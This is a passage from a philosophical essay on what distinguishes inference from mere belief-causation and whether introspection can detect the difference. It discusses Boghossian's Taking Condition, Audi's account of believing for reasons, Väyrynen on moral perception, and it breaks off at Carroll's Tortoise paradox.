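# Whether introspection can reveal if a conclusion was inferred or merely caused

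## What separates an inferred conclusion from a caused one

A person infers a conclusion when she comes to believe it on the basis of premises. But one belief can also merely cause another, with no reasoning in between, through a habit of association, a mood, an accident or a quirk of the brain. Philosophers find the difference easy to recognise in clear cases but hard to state. Whether a person could recognise it in her own case through introspection is a separate question, and no easier to answer.

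In a clear case of inference, a woman wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Paul Boghossian (2012) uses this example in *What is inference?* to explain what he means by "inference". The step is conscious and the thinker's own doing, yet it is quick and takes almost no attention. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2, and Boghossian places the rain case between them, as "System 1.5".

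Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes inferences in this sense from arguments. An argument is a set of propositions, some of them marked as premises and at least one as a conclusion. The argument about rain and streets can appear in a logic book even if nobody believes any of its propositions. An inference occurs in a particular thinker at a particular time. It may give the thinker a new belief, remove an old one, change how sure they are of something, or give an old belief a new basis.

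In one example, a man believes that he is late for class, so he hurries, slips on the pavement and lands on his back. He sees birds in the tree above him and comes to believe that they are there. He would not have this belief if he had not believed he was late, but he did not infer it from his belief that he was late. John Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, and Ru Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, both credit the case to John Pollock and Joe Cruz's *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (1999), the second edition of Pollock's 1986 book.

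### Two ways for one belief to cause another

The woman's belief and the man's both have causes, so the contrast lies between two kinds of causing rather than between having reasons and having causes. Recalling the rain helped to cause her belief about the streets, just as believing he was late helped to cause his belief about the birds. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, also assume that beliefs cause the conclusion in their example of inference. Someone believes that the keys are in the bag or the jacket and that they are not in the jacket, and these two beliefs cause a third, that the keys are in the bag. McHugh and Way add that something more must be going on, because beliefs might also cause a further belief by a brute process in which the thinker does nothing, and they ask what distinguishes inference from "mere causation of belief by belief".

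Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, usually approach this distinction through the basing relation, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Turri imagines a juror who has followed the whole trial and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but who ignores it and believes him guilty because a coin came up heads. Ye gives a similar example of two students, Anna and Barry, who have equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes it on that evidence, while Barry believes it because he hopes so. In the terms of *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997), Barry's belief is justifiable and Anna's is justified.

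A belief can be based on something without being inferred from it. It can rest on an experience, such as the look of the birds, without any premises. A reason can also support a belief that it did not originally produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares this to a rope holding up a hanging plant. People go on believing that tigers are native to Asia long after they have forgotten where they learned it, and philosophers disagree about whether the forgotten source is still the basis. An inference is an event that creates a standing basing relation. Boghossian says that by inferring, a thinker establishes the premises as her reason for the conclusion.

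Turri argues that basing a belief on a reason involves causation, which others take for granted. If eyewitness testimony made no difference to whether a juror believed in the defendant's guilt, or how firmly, then it was not her reason, because reasons make a difference. And when a person has two reasons for a belief but holds it for only one of them, something has to explain why it is that one. Causation accounts for both facts, and Turri finds no other relation that does.

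The best-known objection to causal theories is Keith Lehrer's 1971 case of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a reading of the cards. The lawyer then works out a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence, and he sees that it does, but the crime is so grisly that the argument alone could not make him believe it. Only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. If the argument nevertheless gives him knowledge, as Lehrer thought, then a belief can be based on a reason that does nothing to cause it. Alvin Goldman denied that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, while Korcz thinks the case is a problem for causal theories. Even if it is, the lawyer did not reach his belief through the argument, so the case is more a problem for causal accounts of basing than for causal accounts of inference, where the premises have to bring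 about the conclusion.

### Deviant causal chains

If inference is a kind of causation, we should be able to say which kind. The birds case is an example of a deviant causal chain, in which one belief causes another but the person does not hold the second on the basis of the first. In another well-known example, from Alvin Plantinga, someone is so rattled by the belief that he sees Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts.

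Requiring the first belief to be the immediate mental cause of the second would seem to exclude both chains, since they pass through the body and the world before returning to the mind, but it would still admit cases that don't seem to be inference. In Turri's counterexample, Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and a malfunction in his brain makes this belief directly cause another, that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The lettuce does not seem to be his reason for the second belief. The requirement is also too strict, because people reason in several steps. Someone who infers a second claim from a first and a third from the second would ordinarily count the first among her reasons for the third, though it is not the immediate cause.

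A belief can cause another belief, and be a good reason for it, without being the reason the person holds it. *Believing for Reasons* (Jewell, 2015) gives an example. A man hears thunder, and his belief that it is thundering makes him nervous. He trips, looks up, and sees lightning. His belief about the thunder caused his belief about the lightning and is an excellent reason for it, but he believes there is lightning because he saw it. The example suggests that irrelevance is not the only thing that can keep a caused belief from being inferred, as the cases of lettuce and football or lateness and birds might imply.

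Several recent theories are attempts to repair the causal account. Kevin McCain's, from 2012, relies on interventions, which means deliberately changing one factor to see whether another changes. A belief is based on a reason only if the reason is a direct cause, so that changing the reason changes the belief even when everything else causally relevant is held fixed. This rules out the case of Sylvia and the tea as an example of basing, since with the pain held fixed it makes no difference whether the man believed he saw her. McCain accepts that, on this theory, the last conclusion in a long chain of reasoning depends on the early premises without being based on them. The theory is less helpful with the lettuce case, where the causation seems direct.

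Turri looks instead to the believer's habits of thought. On his account, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as trusting what others tell him or reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Wilt's step from vegetables to football comes from a fault in his brain, not from such a trait. Ye responds with the example of a man who always runs when he believes he is late and always notices when he is running. Believing that he is late therefore regularly leads him to believe that he is running. Although this connection is a settled habit, his belief that he is running isn't based on his belief that he is late.

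Ye argues that these theories go wrong by describing how the causal chain runs instead of explaining why it runs at all. Pressing a mouse button moves the cursor, but only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. Likewise, Ye proposes, a premise triggers a conclusion in genuine basing because the thinker believes that the premise supports it. (Boghossian's Taking Condition is a related requirement on inference.) It is not enough for the belief about support to be one more cause alongside the premise. Ye illustrates this with someone who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that he is perspiring. The two thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he notices the perspiration and comes to believe that he is perspiring. But a version of this example seems to threaten Ye's theory too. Suppose that the thought of the heat excites him only because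 he believes that it supports the claim about perspiring. The belief about support now explains why the premise had its effect, but he still has not drawn the conclusion from the premise.

Korcz reported in 1997 that no analysis was generally accepted, and the many repairs proposed since then suggest that little has changed. Jewell argues that the version with a neurological breakdown, like Wilt's, is a counterexample to every theory on which basing consists in one belief causally sustaining another, unless the theory adds that the thinker is exercising a capacity whose function is to respond to good reasons. Each of the failed theories is meant to describe the right kind of causing without using the word "inferring", but each counts as inference some causal chain that nobody would call one.

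### Why the difference matters

An inferred belief is only as well supported as the premises it comes from. Suppose the woman learns that she dreamed the rain. Unless she has other evidence about the streets, she should give up her belief that they are wet. Now suppose the man on his back looks at his watch and finds that he had half an hour to spare. He loses the belief that caused his belief about the birds, but his belief about the birds is as well supported as before because it rests on what he can see.

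The difference also determines what others may criticise. Boghossian names three features that make inference important to epistemology: it establishes a basis for the conclusion, it opens the conclusion to assessment as resting on good or bad reasons, and it makes the thinker answerable for having reasoned well or badly. The third does not follow from the second. Digestion can also go well or badly, he remarks, but nobody is responsible for digesting badly, except indirectly, because digestion is not under a person's control. If a dry wind had blown all night and the woman knew it, a friend could fairly tell her that she had been careless to infer wet streets from rain. No one could accuse the man of carelessly inferring birds from lateness, because he made no such inference.

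The same test applies to cases closer to reasoning. Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought explains why the second comes next, so the transition is not a blind jolt like Wilt's. But he is not treating his fun as evidence of suffering, so telling him that the second thought doesn't follow from the first would miss the point. If we counted the first thought as a reason, even a terrible one, we would have to count every odd association as bad reasoning for which somebody must answer.

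### What inference is and how anyone could tell

The question of what makes something an inference, which philosophers call constitutive, is different from the question of how a person could discover that an inference has taken place. A coin is counterfeit because of where it came from, but a dealer finds this out by weighing it and looking at its edge. A counterfeit too good for any dealer to detect would still be counterfeit. Similarly, a theory of what inference is might be correct without giving anyone a way to detect inference, and a fairly reliable sign of inference might be no part of what inference is.

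One belief can help cause another without the second being inferred from the first. Suppose a second woman also believes that it rained last night. The thought reminds her that she left a cellar window open, and she rushes out to shut it, slips, and lands in a puddle. She now believes that the streets are wet. The first woman reached the same conclusion, and in both cases the belief that it rained helped to cause it. They may be equally sure of it, though the second woman is, if anything, surer. We cannot tell from the conclusion, or from their confidence in it, how each woman reached it.

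The second woman can remember her fall, as could any passerby, but other cases offer no such help. Turri describes a master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. The slab lies on a scale that reads 25 pounds, give or take one, and he judges it to be the same by eye. He forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Turri uses the case to argue that something must explain which reason it is, but the case also illustrates how hard that might be to find out. The butcher is aware of both reasons, both are good, and he would hold the same belief just as strongly either way.

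Introspection, which is supposed to help here, is a way of learning about one's own mental states without observing one's behaviour as an outsider would. A man who simply feels his anger knows of it by introspection, but a man who concludes that he must be angry because he has been slamming doors does not. To detect an inference, however, it would not be enough to introspect the beliefs at either end. The first woman may be perfectly aware of believing that it rained and that the streets are wet, but she also needs to know that she holds the second belief because of the first, and in the right way. In quick inferences, she may find little in her experience to show this, because the conclusion just seems to come. Boghossian asks what would distinguish someone who thinks the premise and then "finds himself thinking the conclusion" from someone who merely associates the two. He raises this as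 a difficulty about what inference is, but it is also a difficulty for anyone who hopes to detect inference by introspection.

How serious the problem is depends on how much of its own working a reasoner can observe. A learned system with limited self-access has learned how to pass from one state to another, and can detect or report some of those states but few of the processes that connect them. Humans fit this description. Nobody can report the computations by which the visual system turns two flat images into a scene with depth. Korcz imagines bar patrons who believe, after receiving subliminal messages, that the bar sells hot pretzels. They know what they believe but have no idea where the belief came from. Trained neural networks such as language models may also fit the description, although Boghossian would not count their computations as inferences in his sense, on the ground that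 nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning.

Whether introspection can reveal that a conclusion was inferred depends partly on what makes a transition in thought an inference. If a transition counts as inference only when the thinker is aware of what moves her to the conclusion, or could become aware of it, then introspection can reveal part of what makes it an inference. If inference requires only the right sort of causal connection, she might reason well all her life and be no better able to introspect that connection than someone whose conclusions were merely caused.

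## What Audi requires of inference

Robert Audi holds that people can sometimes perceive that an act is wrong without inferring it from anything, even when they already have beliefs from which they could have inferred it. He does not think that inferring a belief requires consciously spelling out its premises, though his claim about perception might suggest that he does. If inference did require this, people could easily detect it by introspection. On Audi's view, however, a person can draw an inference without noticing, and can also hold a belief on the basis of a premise without having drawn any inference.

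### The exchange with Väyrynen

In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) replies to comments that Pekka Väyrynen made at meetings of the American Philosophical Association. On page 17 he takes up Väyrynen's 2014 objection that moral perception is at least tacitly inferential. On page 18 he quotes Väyrynen's 2009 comments on a draft of an earlier paper. These comments concern Gilbert Harman's example of someone who rounds a corner, finds hoodlums setting fire to a cat, and sees at once that what they are doing is wrong. Väyrynen argued that, on Audi's own view, this reaction must be partly caused by background beliefs that connect such acts with wrongness.

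Lower on the same page, Audi considers Väyrynen's suggestion that his case relies on a narrow notion of inference, on which a belief must be "consciously drawn from premises that are explicitly noted as premises or evidence". He replies, "That notion is too narrow, and I do not rely on it." He adds that he has long held that a belief can be inferential, in the sense of resting on another belief, even if the person never infers the one from the other.

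Väyrynen's remark was about what Audi's argument needs, and his reason for making it is clear. The less inference requires, the more beliefs count as inferential, and the harder it is to keep moral perception from being one of them. Since Audi gives up the narrow notion of inference, he has to explain what else keeps the sight of the burning cat from being a premise.

### Reasons without reasoning

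Audi separates believing something for a reason, which is a state, from reasoning one's way to it, which is an event. He illustrates the difference with two noises. A man who is reading at home hears rapid knocking and wonders whether someone is at the door. It occurs to him that the knocking sounds like pecking, and he concludes that there is a woodpecker nearby. On another day he is reading when a vehicle backfires. He believes that someone has driven by because he recognises the noise as a backfire, but he doesn't reason his way to this belief and hardly looks up from the page.

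His belief about the woodpecker is what Audi calls a reasoned belief, since he arrived at it by reasoning. His belief about the driver came to him automatically, but it is inferential in basis because he holds it for a reason, namely his belief that a vehicle backfired. On this view, every reasoned belief is held for a reason, but some beliefs held for a reason are not reasoned. Even the woodpecker case falls short of the narrow notion, since the man can draw his conclusion without concentrating on his premise or saying anything like "hence" to himself.

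Someone who had lived for years beside a busy road might hear the same backfire simply as a vehicle going past. He would believe that a vehicle was passing without basing this on any belief about a backfire. So two people can hear the same sound and believe the same thing, though only one of their beliefs is inferential in basis. Audi concludes that we cannot tell from what someone believes whether the belief is inferential.

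A belief can even gain a new basis without any inference. Suppose a man glimpses someone in the street and believes it is his friend Alasdair. Later he hears that Alasdair's wife has just been at the station. Audi says the man's belief that he saw Alasdair may now be based partly on this news, though he never inferred it from the news.

### Paths and shortcuts

Audi writes on page 19 that an inference takes a person along a mental path from what one or more of her psychological states represent to what another represents. He adds in a footnote that this metaphor does not by itself imply that every inference is an argument run through in the mind, though his own account of inference is broadly propositional. Some philosophers use the word more widely. Mitchell Green, for example, counts it as inference when the perceptual system places an object in space relative to the perceiver. Audi doesn't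 deny that perception involves inference in that technical sense.

Audi says that a person can travel along such a path "without noticing it", but he adds that the mind has shortcuts. In familiar territory, perception can take someone directly to a belief that she would otherwise have had to reach in several steps. She may even believe all the premises she would need and still not have used them.

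Audi holds that perception involves processing information, much of which never becomes conscious. When he recognises a woman named Rosaria at an airport, the colours and shapes he sees are the main causes of his recognition, but he doesn't infer from them that she is Rosaria. He thinks people are tempted to find inferences in perception partly because they confuse this sort of processing with the processing of propositions. He suggests that they are also tempted because they resist foundationalism, the view that some justified beliefs do not get their justification from other beliefs.

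The distinction between paths and shortcuts is reasonable, but it does not provide an introspective test. Someone who makes an inference without noticing it and someone whose mind takes a shortcut both have some information and then find that they hold a belief. Audi explains how the two cases differ, but nothing he says implies that either person could feel the difference.

### The connecting belief

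Audi's most detailed account of believing for a reason is his paper "Belief, Reason, and Inference", from 1986. Philosophers have understood it in ways that seem to conflict, as demanding a belief about support and as saying little about inference. Korcz, who discusses the paper at length, quotes its central analysis. In outline, a person believes *p* for a reason *r* if and only if there is some relation of support such that:

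1. she believes *p* and she believes *r*;
2. she believes that *r* supports *p* in this way, or believes something to that effect;
3. her belief in *r* and her belief about the support are part of what explains why she believes *p*, and together they explain it fully;
4. she is disposed to attribute her belief in *p* to those beliefs, without having to infer that they are responsible and without having gone looking for reasons;
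5. it is no accident that those beliefs produce or sustain her belief in *p*;
6. they do not produce or sustain it by way of some alien intermediary.

Audi therefore requires a connecting belief that links the reason, *r*, to what the person believes on the basis of it, *p*. This resembles Boghossian's Taking Condition, but Audi's requirement is fairly weak. *r* may support *p* by implying, indicating or explaining it, among other things. A small child who has no concept of evidence can meet the condition by taking *r* to be such that if it is true, then so is *p*. None of the six conditions requires the connecting belief to come to mind, and Audi does not require a connecting belief when a belief rests directly on a perceptual experience.

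Audi requires a connecting belief because, in his view, a reason should guide a belief, whereas a mere cause only produces it. Someone who believes that her brakes squeak may come to believe that they are worn. But she won't ordinarily come to believe that she is being a nuisance unless she also thinks that driving with squeaky brakes makes someone a nuisance. The connecting belief is supposed to explain why a reason leads to some beliefs and not others.

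Korcz replies that causes are selective too. The belief that a mug is blue tends to produce only certain other beliefs because of its content and the person's other beliefs, and he sees no need for a further belief about support. He imagines watching a television commercial and coming to believe that Pepsi is good because the advertisements are so clever. If asked why he thinks so, he would talk excitedly about the advertisements, but if he ever consciously thought that clever advertisements mean good soda, he would see that this was ridiculous. Korcz considers this a belief held for a reason without any connecting belief. But the advertisements could equally have merely caused the belief, with the viewer mistaking the cause for a reason, and the example would then support Audi. The viewer's own answer is consistent with both interpretations.

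The connecting belief would not be enough for Audi, because the reason must also help to explain why the person believes the conclusion. Lehrer's lawyer has a connecting belief, but Audi has argued that he is rationalising when he cites his argument, because he would have believed his client guilty despite it if the cards had gone the other way. Korcz replies that the lawyer need not be rationalising if he takes the argument seriously and has no doubts about it.

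The 1986 analysis leaves out the process of moving from premise to conclusion. Its conditions concern what a person believes at a time and what explains that belief, and the man who hears the backfire could satisfy all of them without drawing any inference. So Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, has some ground for citing the paper as an example of work that downplays the psychological process of inference. Audi does require a connecting belief, in that the thinker must see a connection between her reason and her belief, but he doesn't say that she must see it in the course of drawing the conclusion. If every reasoned belief is a belief held for a reason, though, his analysis also applies to conclusions that people do draw, and these need a connecting belief too.

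### Why moral perceptions and intuitions are not inferred

Suppose families are queuing for food from an aid agency, one box each, and the smallest family gets the largest box. Audi says that someone watching may perceive the injustice by seeing the unequal distribution that makes the handout unjust, much as we see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves. He says the observer's sense of injustice rests on no premise and is a direct response to what she sees. He means that it is epistemically direct, so its justification does not pass through other beliefs, however indirect the causal process in her brain may be.

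Audi compares perceiving that an act is wrong with seeing that someone is furious. When a tipsy guest breaks a valuable platter and the host begins to shout, we see the host's anger partly through his red face, without first establishing that his face is red and then concluding that he is angry. Audi admits that we perceive anger through its effects and wrongness through what makes an act wrong, but he doubts that this difference matters. One observer may also perceive directly a fact that another can only infer. Someone who knows the conventions of a culture can hear an insult as a wrong, while a foreigner might have to infer that it is one.

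The observer of the food queue can probably say why the distribution is unjust. Audi expects this, since on his view a sense of injustice normally brings a disposition to believe that the distribution is wrong because it gives more to one family. But she can name the ground of a moral property without having inferred the property from it. When she answers "because they got the biggest box", she may be describing what she saw as unjust rather than stating a premise she reasoned from.

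Audi treats moral intuitions in a similar way. They can take time to form, and *The Good in the Right* (2004) accounts for this by distinguishing conclusions of reflection from conclusions of inference. A conclusion of inference rests on propositions that serve as evidence for it. A conclusion of reflection comes from thinking about a matter as a whole and rests on no such premises. For example, a woman might reread a friend's written apology to decide whether he means it. She may notice that he never mentions what he did, and infer that he is not sorry. Or she may dwell on the letter and find that it seems insincere, without basing her judgment on any particular point in it. She reaches a conclusion by thinking in both cases, but on Audi's view only the first conclusion is inferred.

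### Is reflection just unnoticed inference?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong questions this distinction in *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism*, asking whether reflection, as Audi describes it, involves inference, in which case its conclusions would be inferred. The worry is more serious because Audi rejects the narrow notion of inference, which requires the thinker to have noted the premises as premises. On that notion, the woman who merely finds that the letter rings false would clearly not have inferred anything. But Audi allows unnoticed inferences, and he also allows beliefs to rest on others without inference. The woman may have registered that the letter never mentions the offence, and her judgment may rest on that, which she cannot rule out by reporting that no premise came to mind.

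Sinnott-Armstrong also asks whether someone can be justified in a conclusion of reflection without believing that her reflection is reliable, and whether she must be able to infer the conclusion from something. If she needed either, the intuition might depend on inference after all. Audi's later paper offers answers to both questions. Discussing moral perception, he says that the justification of a moral judgment depends on whether the process behind it is a good enough source of evidence, and he does not require the perceiver to have a view about that process. He also distinguishes between resting on other beliefs and being vulnerable to them. If the woman learned that her friend always writes stiffly, her judgment might lose its justification, but it doesn't follow that it had rested on a belief that he writes naturally. Nor does being able to infer a conclusion show that one did infer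 it. These replies separate reflection from inference in principle, but they leave open which of the two took place on any particular occasion.

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, offers a rival account of the burning cat case, suggesting that such experiences result from habitual, implicit inferences or some similar transition in thought. On this view, the sight of the hoodlums, together with the observer's background moral beliefs, triggers both an emotional response and the representation of the act as bad. Practice has made this so quick that the badness simply strikes the observer. Väyrynen uses "inference" broadly, following Nicholas Sturgeon, who applies the word even when someone cannot state the premises, is unaware of inferring anything, and perhaps is unaware of accepting the premises.

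To support this account, Väyrynen describes a trained physicist, Marie, who looks at a trail of bubbles in a cloud chamber and "just sees" that a proton is passing, without having to figure anything out. Her confidence and speed give us little reason to think that protons appear in her visual experience, because habitual trained judgment would explain her reaction equally well. In another example, Greg, a winemaker, says he tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis, while Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to credit Michael with a discriminative ability that Greg lacks. Greg's judgments are sometimes immediate and Michael's sometimes slow, which suggests that they differ only in degree. If Väyrynen is right, the feeling of simply perceiving a quality is poor evidence that no inference lies behind it.

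Väyrynen claims that his account is simpler than its rival because it appeals only to things we must accept anyway, such as implicit transitions in thought and emotional dispositions. His main target is the thesis that moral properties figure in the content of perceptual experience, which he acknowledges Audi does not endorse. The argument from simplicity is weaker against Audi, because recognising faces already requires information processing without inference, so Audi's shortcuts are not an extra mechanism either. Väyrynen also allows that the transition may be more like recognising a pattern one cannot articulate, and Audi could accept much of that without calling it inference.

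Audi had already replied to the earlier version of the objection, on page 18 of his paper. He grants that background beliefs can affect what a person experiences, and that she may need some of them to have moral concepts at all. He denies that her moral perception, or the belief it produces, must therefore be based on them. The dispute depends on this distinction, which is hard to apply. If the observer stopped believing that it is wrong to cause pointless suffering, and burning cats then ceased to strike her as wrong, Väyrynen could say that she had lost a premise, while Audi could say that she had lost part of the sensibility that let her see the wrong. The case would show that the background belief makes a difference, but they would still disagree about whether it had been her reason.

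Some cases may also be neither clearly inferential nor clearly non-inferential. *Varieties of Inference?* (Malmgren, 2018) argues that, on the standard accounts, justification does not divide strictly into these two classes, because some justified beliefs fit neatly in neither. This argument is about justification rather than a belief's history, but Audi's point about moral perception is also about justification.

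### What a reasoner could notice

On Audi's view, a person who notices herself drawing a conclusion has good but imperfect evidence that an episode of inference took place, since she could sincerely misdescribe what happened. But that inference may not be how she came by the belief. Audi describes a man who takes a noise for a backfire, then remembers that people have been letting off firecrackers. He recalls how muffled the noise was and infers from this that it was a backfire after all. He noticed a real inference, but it only gave a new basis to a belief he already held.

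Failing to notice an inference does not show that a belief is non-inferential. The person may have made the inference too quickly or too absently to notice it. Or there may have been no act of inferring, but the belief may still rest on a premise, as the belief about the passing driver rests on the belief about the backfire. The belief may also rest on no premise at all. Looking inward for an act of inferring cannot distinguish these possibilities.

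The 1986 analysis does describe something else a person can look for by introspection. If she believes something for a reason, she must be disposed to attribute her belief to that reason without investigating. The man who heard the backfire would say, if asked, that he thinks a vehicle passed because he heard it backfire, even though he remembers no reasoning. If he had no tendency to mention the backfire, this would count against its being his reason, whereas his failure to notice an inference would not.

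Korcz thinks this ties reasons too closely to self-knowledge. His example is Wiley, who has read so much about roadrunners and seen so many pictures of them that their images fill his mind. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. From what he has learned, a small blur in this desert is probably a roadrunner, and on that basis he believes he saw one. But he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly, and when asked, he appeals to the clear image. Korcz concludes that the belief rests on evidence Wiley would never cite. Audi could reply that this evidence causes Wiley's belief but is not his reason for it, since he cannot make the connection himself. That would protect Audi's analysis, but Wiley's background knowledge bears directly on the blur and leads him sensibly to the right conclusion, which makes it look much more like his reason than a mere cause.

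People can also attribute a belief to the wrong reason. Korcz also imagines Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that all his beliefs are based on his belief in God. Ezekiel might sincerely explain any of his beliefs this way and be wrong about nearly all of them. Audi's analysis can accommodate the case because it also requires the reason to explain the belief. But Ezekiel cannot use his own conviction that this requirement is met to check whether it is.

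### If inference did require conscious premises

Audi denies that inferring a belief requires consciously drawing it from premises that one notes as premises, but others might accept this requirement. If they were right, an attentive person could usually tell when she had *not* inferred something, because she would have been aware of no premises as she came to believe it. The unnoticed inferences that cause trouble for Audi would not exist. She might later forget her premises, so failing to remember any would be weaker evidence that she had made no inference.

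Introspection would be less decisive in showing that a belief was inferred. Lehrer's lawyer is clearly aware of his premises and notes that they support his conclusion, so even on the strict requirement, awareness of the premises would not establish that a thinker inferred the belief from them.

The requirement would also change what counts as inference. The man who heard the woodpecker would not have inferred anything unless he had marked his thought about the pecking as evidence. The woman who recalls the rain and concludes that the streets are wet might not have inferred anything either, since she gives the step almost no attention. Small children would make very few inferences. All these people would still hold beliefs that depend on other beliefs for support, and it would be wrong to class them with the man who slipped on the pavement and saw the birds. Anyone who adopted the requirement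 would need another name for what these people do, and would then have to ask whether introspection could detect it.

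## The view that a reasoner must take its premises as support

Audi holds that a person who believes something for a reason must see a connection between the reason and the belief. Boghossian, unlike Audi, says that she must see it in the course of drawing the conclusion. In his view, a woman who infers from last night's rain that the streets are wet regards the rain as support for that conclusion, and draws it because she does. If so, a reasoner who introspects has something to look for besides her beliefs in the premises and the conclusion. It is less clear what that is, since philosophers have variously described it as a belief, rule-following, an intellectual seeming and a feeling.

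### Frege's definition and Boghossian's two conditions

The idea comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who defined inferring as making a judgment "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". Read strictly, this definition excludes people who reason from a false premise, or from one that does not support the conclusion, even though they are still inferring. Boghossian loosens it so that a thinker infers *q* from *p* when she judges *q* because she takes *p*, which she accepts as true, to support *q*.

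The Taking Condition, as Paul Boghossian first worded it in *What is inference?*, is that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion "because of that fact". A student may check a proof and agree that it works, yet believe the theorem only because her teacher announced it. She takes the premises to support the theorem, but she has not inferred it from them.

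Crispin Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, “What is inference”*, points out that people also infer from things they merely suppose. A detective may suppose that the gardener is guilty and infer that he had a key, without believing either. Wright therefore suggests speaking of what a thinker accepts rather than judges, and counts a supposition as something she accepts within a limited context.

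Boghossian's paper contains a second requirement, the self-awareness condition, in a passage that Wright quotes. The reasoning that interests Boghossian is a mental action, and the person performing it must know what moves him from his premises to his conclusion, or at least be able to find out. This differs from the Taking Condition, which concerns what leads him to the conclusion rather than his ability to know it.

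Some reasoning clearly meets both conditions. A person considers something she believes, asks herself what follows from it, thinks of an answer, checks that it is plausible and accepts it. Boghossian calls this reasoning 2.0 and thinks it is more common than philosophers now like to admit. Before the 2016 American election, for instance, many people probably asked themselves whether there was any evidence for the conventional wisdom that Donald Trump would lose. But most inferences are like the one about the rain, in which the reasoner doesn't ask what follows or notice taking anything as support for the conclusion.

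Boghossian holds that taking occurs in these cases too, but tacitly. He compares it to unlocking a phone. At first the owner follows the instructions one by one, and later she unlocks the phone while thinking about something else. On his view, the instructions still guide her, since she tries to recall the rule she was following if the phone fails to respond.

### Arguments from association and responsibility

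Boghossian argues for the taking requirement partly by ruling out other accounts of what inference needs besides causation. Hilary Kornblith proposed that a transition between mental states is reasoning when the states interact on the basis of their content. But the depressive's thought that he is having fun prompts his thought of suffering because of its content, and he is not reasoning. His fun is no evidence of suffering, but that cannot be why, because people often reason, badly, from premises that are no evidence for their conclusions. Boghossian concludes that the depressive is not reasoning because he does not *take* his fun to be evidence of suffering.

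Boghossian relies most on an argument about responsibility. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Nobody is to blame for the visual processing that produces the illusion, though a person who knows about it can be at fault for believing what she sees. With an inference, we criticise the person for the step itself. Boghossian thinks this makes sense only if the step is something she did. Taking her premises to support her conclusion would explain how she did it, since she approved of the step and made it because she approved.

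Mark Richard, whose objections Boghossian discusses at length, denies that people must perform their reasoning to be responsible for it. A vice-president for quality control is responsible for what happens on the assembly line, though she assembles nothing. Similarly, a man whose light won't come on may find himself believing that he pulled a wire loose when he changed the bulb. He never observed the process that produced this belief, but he can check the belief and then keep it or give it up.

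Boghossian replies that this makes the man responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning. The man would be just as responsible for a belief that had popped into his head by association. Richard answers that we hold adults responsible for implicit biases, which are mechanisms rather than beliefs. Boghossian thinks we do so only because people now know that they have such biases. A man who doesn't know he is colour-blind makes faulty judgments about colour, but he is not irrational.

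The case of the colour-blind man suggests that responsibility for a process requires some awareness of it, but it is harder to derive the Taking Condition from this. A woman who knows that she tends to jump to conclusions about strangers might be responsible for her latest conclusion because of that general knowledge, even if she didn't take anything to support it. Boghossian claims only that taking is one clear way for reasoning to be something the thinker does, and that he sees no obvious alternative.

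### Open to reflection by definition

Under the Taking Condition, a thinker moves to her conclusion partly because she takes her premises to support it. Under the self-awareness condition, she can become aware of why she moves to it. If both conditions hold, every inference is by definition open to the reasoner's reflection, since she can become aware that she drew her conclusion from those premises because she took them to support it.

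This result requires both conditions. If only the Taking Condition held, the state of taking might be one the thinker could never discover. If only the self-awareness condition held, she could discover why she reached her conclusion, but the explanation need not have anything to do with support.

The result follows from a definition, so it doesn't show how well people know their own minds. Richard describes a man who often sees two acquaintances, Joe and Jerome, at conventions, until one day it comes to him that they are sleeping together. He cannot say what evidence led him to this. Richard thinks that at least some such cases are inferences from premises the thinker cannot identify. Boghossian would rather call this one an intuition, no doubt caused by the man's past experience of Joe and Jerome but not inferred from premises he was unaware of. If Boghossian is right, an experimenter who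 found that people often cannot say what led them to a conclusion would have shown that they infer less often than we thought, without finding any inference hidden from the person who made it.

The definition also allows false positives. Even if a thinker can become aware of every inference she makes, she may seem to remember inferring something that she came to believe in another way. A woman who cannot recall why she distrusts a colleague may think of a good reason and assume that it was her reason all along.

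A further difficulty is how a reasoner becomes aware of taking her premises to support her conclusion. Boghossian grants that people notice no such taking in ordinary inferences, but he does not count this against his view because, he argues, many conscious states have no distinctive feel. Someone looking around a room, for example, accepts many propositions about it without words or any accompanying sensation. He calls the felt quality of experience "often useless as a guide to the contents of our conscious mental lives" and says we need a theory to work out what is there.

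A thinker therefore cannot expect to discover whether she took her premises as support by attending to how her inference felt. She might do better to ask herself why she believes the conclusion, for example that the streets are wet. If she answers that it rained, she shows that she now takes the rain to support that conclusion. But she might give the same answer if the thought of rain had merely reminded her of wet streets and she had only then noticed that rain was good evidence for them.

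### Taking as a belief

The simplest proposal is that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. Lewis Carroll raised the standard difficulty for this in 1895, in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. It concerns a short argument:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
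- (Z) So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and Achilles has to bring him to accept Z. Achilles naturally asks him to accept the missing link as well, and the trouble begins:

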